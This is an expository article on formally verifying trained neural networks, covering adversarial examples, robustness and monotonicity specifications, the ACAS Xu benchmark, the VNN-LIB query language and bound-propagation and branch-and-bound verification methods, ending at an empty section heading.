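# Checking a trained neural network for robustness, fairness and security: what analysis of the fixed model can establish

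## What does it mean to check a network that has already been trained?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training program adjusts them gradually until the function gives mostly correct outputs on a collection of examples. The weights stop changing when training ends, so the resulting fixed model always gives the same output for the same input. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call it a "pure function" in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. Checking a trained network means finding out something about that function, usually before anyone relies on it.

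Most of what people want to know about a trained network concerns its robustness, fairness or security. A network is robust if similar inputs get similar outputs. It is fair if its decisions do not depend too much on a legally protected attribute such as race or gender. It is secure if an attacker cannot manipulate its behaviour with a specially made input or by tampering with its training. A network can have one of these properties and still perform badly. Singh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that puts every input into the same class, which makes it perfectly robust but very inaccurate.

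### The network as a function

A neural network applies a series of layers, one after another. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) write the output of layer i as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ holds the constants, and σ is the nonlinear function.

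Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use an example that fits on three lines, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂),  z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃,  y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

If the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then z₁ and z₂ are both 1, z₃ is 4, z₄ is 1, and the outputs are y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9. If the network is a classifier, each output is the score of one class and the network picks the class with the highest score, so it assigns this input to class 1. Networks in everyday use can have billions of weights and other kinds of layers, and their outputs may be steering commands or scores for the next word of a text, but they are still functions built from small pieces like these.

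### Adversarial examples

Until about 2013, people usually judged an image classifier by counting its errors on test images not used in its training. They assumed that if it classified a picture correctly, it would also correctly classify any picture that looked the same. Work on spam filters had already raised the problem of deliberately altered inputs, as Urban and Miné (2021) recall in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for exceptions to the assumption in neural networks and found them, as they reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

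They started from a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign l to x + r, with every pixel still in its permitted range. Because the exact minimum is hard to find, they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises any label other than l, and the constant c sets the balance between them. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified and that people could hardly tell from the original. They called these images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures altered for the image classifier AlexNet, the network classified every one as "ostrich".

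Random noise does far less damage than a deliberately chosen change. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a chosen change with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person, but a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in pockets of very low probability that lie close to almost every ordinary image, but said they did not know how common these pockets are.

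Linear classifiers have this problem too, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, although many readers had taken it for a defect of deep networks in particular. Some of the classifiers in the original experiments were linear. More than a decade later, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues describe the problem as unresolved in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that it affects most networks of a kind long standard for images.

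### The verification problem

A network can score well on test images and still fail on images very close to each of them, so we would like to determine whether it is right on all the neighbouring images at once. Programmers have long had this kind of ambition. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts how Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small program computes the factorial of its input. Turing could compare the program with a mathematical definition of the factorial. A picture of a cat has no such definition, so for neural networks people settle for checking conditions that any acceptable network would have to meet.

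Cordeiro and colleagues put the general problem like this. Given a network f, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs, decide whether

for every input x, if P(x) is true then Q(f(x)) is true.

P and Q together are the specification. For robustness around one image of a handwritten 7, P(x) might be "each of the 784 pixels of x differs from the original by at most 0.1", and Q might be "the score for 7 is the highest". A counterexample is an input for which P is true and Q is false, and an adversarial example is a counterexample to a robustness specification. Even this P covers infinitely many images if pixels can take any value in the range, so nobody can check them all by running the network on each one.

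The three-line network above is small enough to verify on paper. For example, we can prove that y₁ is never below y₂. ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least zero. Then y₁, which equals z₃, is at least zero, and y₂, which is −2z₃ − z₄, is at most zero. The property therefore holds for every input, and the proof does not require running the network. A slightly stronger property, that y₁ is always strictly greater than y₂, fails for the input (−1, 0), because every unit outputs zero and the scores tie.

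A verifier is a program that attempts this kind of reasoning automatically and returns one of three answers: holds, violated or unknown. For example, suppose both inputs vary between −1 and 1, and a simple verifier tracks only the range of each unit. It finds that z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so z₁ + 3z₂, and therefore y₁, is at most 8. If asked whether y₁ always stays below 7, it returns "unknown", because a bound of 8 is too loose to settle the question. The property does hold, since z₁ and z₂ cannot both be 2 for the same input and y₁ never exceeds 6, but the verifier misses this because it tracks each range separately.

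A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns "holds" for every property that is true. The range-tracking verifier is sound but incomplete. One can rely on a "holds" only if the verifier is sound, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is also sound.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives essentially these definitions and notes that other authors use different ones. They differ mostly over the answer "violated". Liu and colleagues allow a sound verifier to return "violated" wrongly unless it is also complete, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires every counterexample from a sound verifier to be genuine. Anyone reading a tool's output has to know which convention applies, because an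 incomplete method can raise what Urban and Miné call a false alarm. This happens when the method's overestimate of the possible outputs includes forbidden ones, although none of the real outputs is forbidden. If the tool supplies an actual input as a counterexample, running the network on it shows whether the violation is real.

A certificate is the evidence behind a verdict of "holds". It is usually a proof, but it can also be a statistical statement with a known chance of error. For example, *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents a sampling algorithm with a proof that its answer is wrong with probability at most δ.

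### One network, or a way of making networks

Whether a trained network is robust is a separate question from whether its training method yields robust networks, though people confuse the two. We can write the training method as a function A that takes a data set D and some random choices s, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples, and returns a network f = A(D, s). The first question concerns only f, while the second concerns A and therefore all the networks that A might return for other data and other random choices. Urban and Miné call the training phase highly non-deterministic, so there can be many such networks.

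One claim about a trained network is that it assigns the label 7 to every image within 0.1 of a particular image. A proof settles this claim and stays valid no matter how the network was produced. A claim about a training method could be that at least 99 in 100 of the networks it produces from fresh samples of digits have that property. No analysis of a single network can settle this, because each trained network is one data point about the method.

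Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of a standard set of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The two networks had error rates of 2 and 2.1 percent on ordinary test images. The researchers then altered the test images until the first network got all of them wrong. The second network misclassified only 5.9 percent of the altered images, compared with 2.4 percent for images with random noise of similar size, so most counterexamples to the first network were not counterexamples to the second. The second network was not robust either. The researchers could build images that it misclassified every time, and when they enlarged the changes meant for the first network from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43 percent. The vulnerability seems to come from the training method and the data, but the exact failures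 are specific to each network.

Knowing how a network was trained also doesn't establish that it meets its specifications. In certified training, a family of methods that Singh and colleagues survey, a verifier runs during training, and its results are used to adjust the weights so that the network is easier to prove safe. Networks trained this way are more likely to meet their specifications, but anyone who wants to know whether the network they are going to install does so still has to run the verifier on it. Some properties belong only to training methods, so they can't be checked by examining a finished network.

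### Four kinds of analysis, and what the analyst can see

Someone with a fixed model can try to prove that it has certain properties, search for inputs on which it fails, run it on random inputs, or inspect its weights and inner workings. The 2013 paper on adversarial examples contains early forms of all four methods, and its results give a fair idea of how they differ.

One way to prove robustness is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. For a ReLU layer, the bound is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for the network. If it is small enough, adversarial examples within a given distance are impossible. The eight bounds they list range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. This bound is valid but too large to guarantee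 much. As they point out, it is not evidence of fragility either, since the true magnification may be far below the bound.

By contrast, each success of their search by optimisation is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and check the label. If the search finds nothing, the question remains open, since a better search might have succeeded.

Random sampling estimates how often failures occur under a chosen distribution of inputs, but it can miss rare failures. Two of the digit networks made no errors under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, yet both failed on every image after a deliberately chosen change of about 0.06.

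"Intriguing properties of neural networks" examined the images that most strongly activate a given unit and found that they shared a feature, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom of the digit. Random mixtures of units gave groups of images that were just as easy to interpret, so the shared stroke does not show that the single unit is special. The paper adds that this kind of analysis does not explain the network's behaviour on other inputs.

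An analyst's access to the model determines which of these methods they can use. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also see the model's weights and code. Sampling and some forms of search need only black-box access. Inspection needs white-box access, as do searches that follow the network's gradients (the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs). Most verifiers also need white-box access, although Singh and colleagues note that black-box verifiers exist for models whose owners keep the weights secret.

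Definitions of white-box access vary. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) include the ability to train the model further in white-box access, use "grey-box" for partial access to the model's internals, and put training data and documentation in a separate class, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and the whole training pipeline as white-box. The 2024 division is more useful for a fixed model, because the weights and architecture determine the function it computes, while the training data help explain how it came to compute that function.

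Researchers disagree about how much access an outside examiner should get. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for black-box access as the minimum, partly because its evidence can be attributed to the system itself and partly because the same tests still work after the developer changes the training pipeline. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and that such tests have proved unreliable at finding adversarial inputs and planted behaviours. The disagreement is only partial, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient. Their argument is strongest when a test finds a failure, because that failure clearly belongs to the system. Finding no failures is much less reassuring, both because so many inputs remain untested and because, as Casper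 and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the tests in advance can change the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

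## What can be demanded of a network when nobody can write down its correct behaviour?

Before anyone can prove or test anything about a network, they have to state what it is supposed to do. The mathematical definition of the factorial gave Turing a full specification, a condition that only a correct program can meet. Nobody has such a specification for "this picture contains a pedestrian". A pedestrian may be a toddler, a man on crutches or a pair of legs below an umbrella, and no one knows how to express what these have in common as a formula about pixel values. Engineers therefore train a network on labelled pictures instead of writing the rule themselves.

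Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to specify a task that imitates human perception. They accept that some other networks can be fully specified, such as one trained to sort numbers, which must return the same numbers in ascending order. They also accept that a whole machine can have a precise requirement. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking can be required to keep its distance to any obstacle greater than some Δ whenever it is moving. This requirement doesn't depend on what a pedestrian looks like, but it covers the camera, the network, the brakes and the road together, and it doesn't determine what the network must output for a given picture. If the network misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects her in the next, the car may still stop in time. Seshia and several co-authors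 had earlier derived constraints on a network's inputs from requirements of this kind, but only to guide the search for counterexamples.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness but gives no formula for it. Anyone who wants to check such a requirement has to choose a formula. The usual choice is a partial specification, which is a condition that every acceptable network has to meet but that many unacceptable ones may meet too.

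### The partial specifications in use

Cordeiro and colleagues sort these conditions into geometric properties, hyperproperties and domain-specific properties. In their survey, Seshia and colleagues list more categories, with separate entries for properties such as monotonicity and fairness, and warn that the entries overlap.

Geometric properties depend only on distances between inputs and ignore what the inputs mean. The most common is local robustness. For a given input x and a radius ε, it requires that

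for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε then f assigns x′ and x to the same class.

The bars stand for a measure of distance. If the distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel, and ε is 0.1, this formula is nearly the handwritten-7 example from the previous section. That example required the label 7, whereas this formula only requires the label to stay the same, right or wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues use scores instead of labels, requiring ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ to be at most δ. The two versions can disagree because scores can change a lot without changing which class has the highest, while a tiny change can alter the label if two classes are nearly tied.

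Equivalence of two networks f and g is also a geometric property in this scheme, at least when it covers only a limited region of inputs. It requires that

for every x in the region, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε,

or, in a weaker form, that f and g predict the same class. A company might use this after shrinking a network to fit on a phone, to make sure that the small version behaves like the large one. If the large one mistakes cyclists for lamp posts, an equivalent small one will make almost the same mistakes.

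Domain-specific properties draw on knowledge of what the numbers stand for. They usually take an if-then form: if the inputs lie in certain ranges, the outputs must lie in certain ranges. More elaborate conditions are possible. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, consider a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum from its current state, which consists of its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. A damped pendulum only loses energy, so the prediction has to satisfy

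E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω), where E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

with m the mass, l the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. They also propose a condition for image classifiers that takes account of how bad each mistake is. If d(i, j) is the cost of answering j when the truth is i, and P(j|x) is the probability that the network gives to j, then the expected cost, the sum of d(i, j)P(j|x) over all labels j, must stay below a threshold. Confusing a hamster with a mouse could then cost little, and confusing a tree with a car a great deal.

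Hyperproperties compare two or more runs of the same network. (Cordeiro and colleagues stress instead that they apply to all inputs, but the two ideas differ: "y₁ is never below y₂", proved earlier for the three-line network, covers all inputs and concerns one run at a time.) Monotonicity is a simple example. If one loan applicant has a higher income than another, all else being equal, and the network approves the poorer applicant, it should approve the richer one as well. Seshia and colleagues write this as

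for all x₁ and x₂, if x₁ ⪯ x₂ then f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂),

where ⪯ means "ranks no higher than". The output y₁ of the three-line network is monotone in x₁, because z₁ and z₂ can only rise when x₁ rises, and y₁ adds them up with positive weights. It is not monotone in x₂. With x₁ fixed at 1, it falls from 4 to 3 as x₂ goes from 0 to 0.5, and it is back at 4 when x₂ reaches 3.

Such a formula is easy to get slightly wrong. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, print a version of monotonicity that orders two inputs by one feature and lets all their other features differ. Taken literally, this is much too strong. If the feature is income, two applicants with equal incomes satisfy the condition in both directions, so they would have to get identical scores whatever their debts, and the score could depend only on income. Boetius and Leue presumably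 did not intend this, but a verifier would check the formula as printed.

Global robustness extends local robustness from one chosen input to all of them:

for all x₁ and x₂, if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ then |fⱼ(x₁) − fⱼ(x₂)| ≤ ε for every output j.

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of inputs, such as two nearby images. Individual fairness has the same form, but compares similar people instead. These properties take a lot of computation to check. To prove global robustness in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had to reason about two copies of the network at once over the whole input space, and they succeeded only for small networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still describes most verification work as concerned with local robustness.

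### A rule that engineers could write

Theield's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, shows what a good domain-specific rule looks like. It is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first built it as a table that mapped sensor measurements to advice. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes.

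The system uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ, both measured relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

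Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the software formulated the rules for checking these networks. Property 3 states, in words, that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues give it in numbers, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

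then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The rule's numerical bounds cover far fewer situations than its description in words. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so the rule applies only when they are less than a second from meeting, and not to an intruder 3,000 feet away. The angle ψ runs from −π to π, and both ends of that range represent a head-on course, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes an intruder whose course is two degrees off head-on in one direction but excludes one that is two degrees off in the other.

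Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks on which they tested it. They left out the three networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would keep their vertical separation for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) includes the 60-second network and reports that it violates the property. This need not be a fault in the network, because "clear of conflict" may be sensible advice if the two aircraft will pass each other within a second and stay at different heights for a minute. The specification therefore includes the list of networks as well as the ranges, and stating the property without them makes a false claim.

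Two of the other rules show what can happen after a verifier finds a counterexample. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable, so they dropped the rule. Property 8 limits what one network may advise after a "weak left" when the vertical separation is large. Its counterexample conflicted with the original table, so they planned to retrain the network. They could settle the second case because they had the table to consult. ACAS Xu is unusual in having such a reference, and in having inputs that each mean something to an engineer. A network that detects pedestrians has no table of all possible pictures to check against, and a single pixel means too little for anyone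 to write a rule about it.

### The constant network

Partial specifications can be very easy to satisfy. A constant network, which always returns the same scores, is perfectly robust, as Singh and colleagues noted. It is also monotone, and because it treats everyone alike, it is perfectly fair under some definitions. It also satisfies property 3 if it always answers "strong right".

A specification must require different answers in different places to exclude a constant network. In the ACAS Xu rules, property 5 requires a particular network to output "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and property 6 requires the same network to output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. No constant network can satisfy both. For an image classifier, the labels of known images can serve the same purpose. A constant network would satisfy a specification that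 only required the label not to change within each image's neighbourhood, but not one that required the label 7 throughout the neighbourhood of one image and the label 3 throughout the neighbourhood of another.

Boetius and Leue point out that only constant classifiers satisfy the strictest form of global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a distance δ of each other to get the same label. If we blend a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than δ, the label can't change at any step, so both pictures get the same label. Any two pictures with pixels in a fixed range can be blended like this, so every picture gets the same label. A useful classifier must have a boundary somewhere between cats and dogs, and two pictures just on either side of it will violate the rule.

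There are several ways to relax this requirement. The formula given earlier limits the change in scores, so labels may still change where two classes are nearly tied. Confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues mention as a more recent idea, allows the label to change only for inputs close to the boundary. Another version gives the network an extra answer, ⊥, meaning "not robust here". For any two nearby inputs, the network must give both the same label or answer ⊥ to at least one. This lets a classifier decline to answer near a boundary or on meaningless noise. But a network that always answers ⊥ also satisfies this rule, so the rule is of little use without a separate requirement that the network recognise cats and dogs.

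### Which inputs should the demand cover?

Local robustness depends on the perturbation set, the collection of changed inputs around a given one. For images, people care about roughly every picture that looks the same as the original to a person, and they use the set of all pictures within a distance ε of the original as a substitute.

A limit on how much each pixel may change is a poor substitute for human judgement of which pictures show the same digit. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel may change the pixels along its edges from 0 to 1. The shifted picture is then far outside a set that allows changes of 0.1 per pixel, although anyone would read the same digit. A larger radius soon includes pictures that should have a different label. At a radius of ε = 0.5, the set around every picture includes a uniform grey one with all pixels at 0.5. No network can label that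 grey picture both as a 3 and as a 7, so none can be correct and robust around both digits at this radius. Some range of radii in between is reasonable, but no formula determines it. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs of an ACAS Xu network and found a counterexample for one at a radius of 0.05, while others had none even at 0.1. They concluded that the acceptable radius would have to be set separately for each input.

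Seshia and colleagues suggest defining similarity in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. Let s be a description of a scene, such as the positions of cars and cyclists, and let R be a procedure that renders it as a picture. Semantic robustness requires that

for all s and s′, if s ≈ s′ then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

Moving a cyclist half a metre to the left is a small change in the description s, even if it alters thousands of pixels. The difficulty is then in supplying R, a procedure that turns descriptions into realistic pictures.

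A generative model, a network trained to produce pictures, can fill this role. For example, one can train it to turn clear streets into foggy ones, then use a verifier to check whether the classifier correctly labels everything the model can produce from a given street. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes this approach and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. If the model never produces thick fog, a proof of "robustness to fog" does not cover thick fog. If it produces smears that no camera would record, the verifier may report a failure that will never occur on the road. Such failures can still be useful, because they may point to inputs on which the generative model needs more training. A successful proof still holds for every picture in the set, whether or not those pictures represent real fog accurately.

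Boetius and Leue also put networks into their specifications, but without this weakness. One auxiliary network generates the pairs of inputs to compare, and another determines whether the pair of outputs is acceptable. They build both by hand, without training, to compute the conditions exactly. This is possible because a condition like "these two inputs differ by at most δ" has an exact formula, while the appearance of fog does not.

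It is harder to decide which inputs a specification should cover. Requiring local robustness around known images covers almost none of the input space. For images of 784 pixels, the region that allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1 takes up at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, and 60,000 such regions together take up less than 10⁻⁵⁴³. Most of the rest looks like television static and will never reach the network. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs that the network will meet in operation, which they call the data manifold, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. In most cases, they add, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of this manifold, so people approximate it with small regions around the training images. Boetius and Leue object to relying on such regions because a network in use is very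 likely to meet inputs that are not close to any known one. Both points seem right. Demands on all inputs cover an unfamiliar picture of a real street, but they also spend effort on static, and a network may fail them for reasons that don't matter.

### Writing the demand in a form that a verifier can read

People have to write a demand in a language the verifier accepts. Most verifiers read VNN-LIB, a small language for conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. The network comes in a separate file in ONNX, a widely used format. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so its author has to write the opposite of the property. For property 3, the query contains the five input ranges and the condition that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If no input satisfies all these conditions, the property holds.

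Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB language suited little beyond local robustness and simple if-then ranges. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a specification in it consists of upper and lower limits on each input, limits on each output, and a comparison between one output and some of the others. A specification could refer to only one run of one network, so it could not directly express monotonicity, global robustness or the equivalence of two networks. It also could not refer to units inside the network, or state whether the verifier should reason about exact real numbers or the rounded numbers that computers use. Specifications were also long. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, local robustness for one small image takes a line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

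People worked around the one-network limit by merging two networks, or two copies of one, into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, raise two objections to this. The verifier can no longer tell that two copies are identical, so it can't reuse results about one for the other. The merged file is also not the one that people will run. They also criticise version 1.0 for having no formal grammar, which led verifier developers to implement incompatible variants, and no formal definition of what a query means, without which no one can prove that a verifier checks the intended property.

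*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version of the query language on 14 December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in their hidden layers. It can also declare that two networks are the same, as global robustness requires, or that they have the same structure but different weights, which is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining. The query's author must state which type of number it uses. Choosing "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, though the result may then not hold for the network as computers run it. Roy and colleagues formally define the language's grammar and meaning, and have written both in a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions and proofs for consistency. They also reported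 that VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, would use benchmarks in the new language in 2026.

VNN-LIB still expresses only one query at a time. Checking local robustness around each of 10,000 images therefore requires another program to generate the queries, and two research languages do this. CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, lets users load a data set and several networks by name and write one condition about all of them. In one example, two networks take five inputs between 0 and 1, and their first outputs must never differ by more than 0.125. CAISAR translates such conditions for nine existing verifiers. It does this partly by building pieces of the condition into the network file, so the objection to verifying a file that nobody will run applies here too.

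Vehicle, the other language, includes the size of each array of numbers in its type, so it can reject a condition that compares arrays of different sizes before verification starts. Users can write conditions in the original quantities, such as metres, and specify how to convert these to the network's inputs. Vehicle can also pass a proved property to a proof assistant for use in a proof about a larger system. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and can't combine several of them on one problem.

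## How can a program prove that no input in a region breaks a property?

The simple verifier in the first section returned "unknown" because it tracked the range of each unit separately. Better verifiers keep track of how the units depend on one another, or divide the problem into cases that are easier to settle. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how these methods work:

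z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁),  h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = 3 − h₁ − h₂

The first layer comes from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's three-line network, but here z is a neuron's value before the ReLU and h is its value after. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the task is to prove that y is always above 0. This is true because the smallest value of y is 1.

### Interval propagation

All the methods here rely on bound propagation, which computes limits for each layer from the limits of the previous layer. In the simplest version, the limits are a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. To get the range of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each incoming range by its weight, swaps the two ends if the weight is negative, and adds up the results. A ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

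In the example, z₁ and z₂ both get the range [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ both get [0, 2]. These ranges give y a lower bound of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is too low because, as before, h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 2 for the same input. h₁ is 2 only at (1, 1), and h₂ is 2 only at (1, −1).

Interval propagation works better on smaller regions. If both inputs vary between −r and r, the interval bound is y ≥ 3 − 4r, which proves the property for any r below 0.75. The true minimum is 3 − 2r, so the property holds for any r below 1.5. Singh and colleagues note that many verifiers run interval propagation first because it takes so little computation, and use more demanding methods only if it fails.

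### Linear relaxation

A verifier can account for the inputs that z₁ and z₂ share by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the inputs instead of plain numbers. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU can cause difficulty. Suppose z has the range [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and h = 0. The difficulty arises only when l is negative and u is positive, which leaves the neuron undecided.

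The graph of an undecided ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies on or above the whole graph, which gives the upper bound

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For a lower bound, the verifier can use h ≥ αz with any slope α between 0 and 1. The method is called a relaxation because it allows h to take any value between the two lines, including values the real neuron never produces.

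With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. The output y subtracts h₁ and h₂, so a lower bound on y needs the upper line of each:

y ≥ 3 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 1 − x₁ ≥ 0.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound narrowly fails to prove the property, because the property requires y to be above 0 and the bound allows it to equal 0. For inputs between −r and r, the lower bound on y is 3 − 3r, so this method proves the property for any r below 1.

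CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, apply the same idea to deep networks. They start from the output and replace each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient. This gives an expression in the previous layer's neurons, and they repeat the step until only the inputs remain. According to Singh and colleagues, the computation needed to bound one neuron this way grows with the number of layers and with the square of the largest layer's width.

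The lines depend on the ranges l and u, so loose ranges in early layers lead to loose bounds later. If the verifier had established only that z₁ and z₂ lie between −10 and 10, the upper line would be z/2 + 5 and the bound on y would fall from 0 to −8.

A verifier can prove more about a classifier by bounding the difference between two scores than by bounding each score separately. Singh and colleagues work through a small network whose first class should always have the higher score. Using zonotopes, another form of linear relaxation, the verifier bounds the first score between 0.56 and 2.05 and the second between −1.05 and 1.64. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first score is always higher. When the verifier directly bounds the first score minus the second, the shared terms cancel and the difference is at least 0.11, which proves the property. The lines of CROWN and DeepPoly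 also prove it, with a lower bound of 0.2.

### Branch and bound

The relaxation loses precision only at undecided neurons. A verifier can remove this loss by treating the two states of a neuron as separate cases. In one case z ≥ 0 and h = z, and in the other z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The example has two undecided neurons and therefore four cases, and y is a linear function of the inputs in each:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output y | Smallest y |
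|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 − 2x₁ | 1 |
| on | off | 3 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| off | on | 3 − x₁ + x₂ | 1 |
| off | off | 3 | 3 |

Every input falls under at least one of the four cases, so y is at least 1 everywhere. This bound is exact, because y equals 1 at the input (1, 0).

Branch and bound can avoid going through all the cases. The verifier splits one neuron, computes a bound for each half, and splits further only where the bound is too weak. Suppose it splits neuron 1 first. If neuron 1 is off, then y = 3 − h₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives y ≥ 2 − z₂/2 ≥ 1, so this half needs no further splitting. If neuron 1 is on, the bound is y ≥ 2 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is still 0 at the input (1, 1), so the verifier has to split neuron 2 as well. It ends up with three final cases instead of four. In a large network, settling one case early can make it unnecessary to check a great many others.

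The order of the splits affects how much work remains. Trying every possible split to find the best one would itself take a lot of computation, so verifiers use rough estimates. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe one strategy that scores each undecided neuron by how much splitting it should improve the bound.

A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the example's region in half at x₁ = 0, linear relaxation gives y ≥ 5/3 on the left half and y ≥ 1/3 on the right, which completes the proof. The same cut doesn't help interval propagation, because the right half still contains both (1, 1) and (1, −1). Interval propagation succeeds if the verifier instead cuts the range of x₂ into three equal parts, which gives y ≥ 1/3 on each. Input splitting becomes impractical for images, where halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT, a verifier developed at the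 French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ones, as its developers explain in the competition report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, finding the smallest y is a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently, and the solution is an actual input to the network. If the property had been "y is above 1.5", solving the case with both neurons on would have produced the counterexample (1, 0), where y = 1. Branch and bound on neurons is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Smoothly curved functions never become exactly linear, however often the verifier splits their range. Singh and colleagues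 point out that verification is undecidable for networks in general, which means that no program can always settle it.

### Exact encodings

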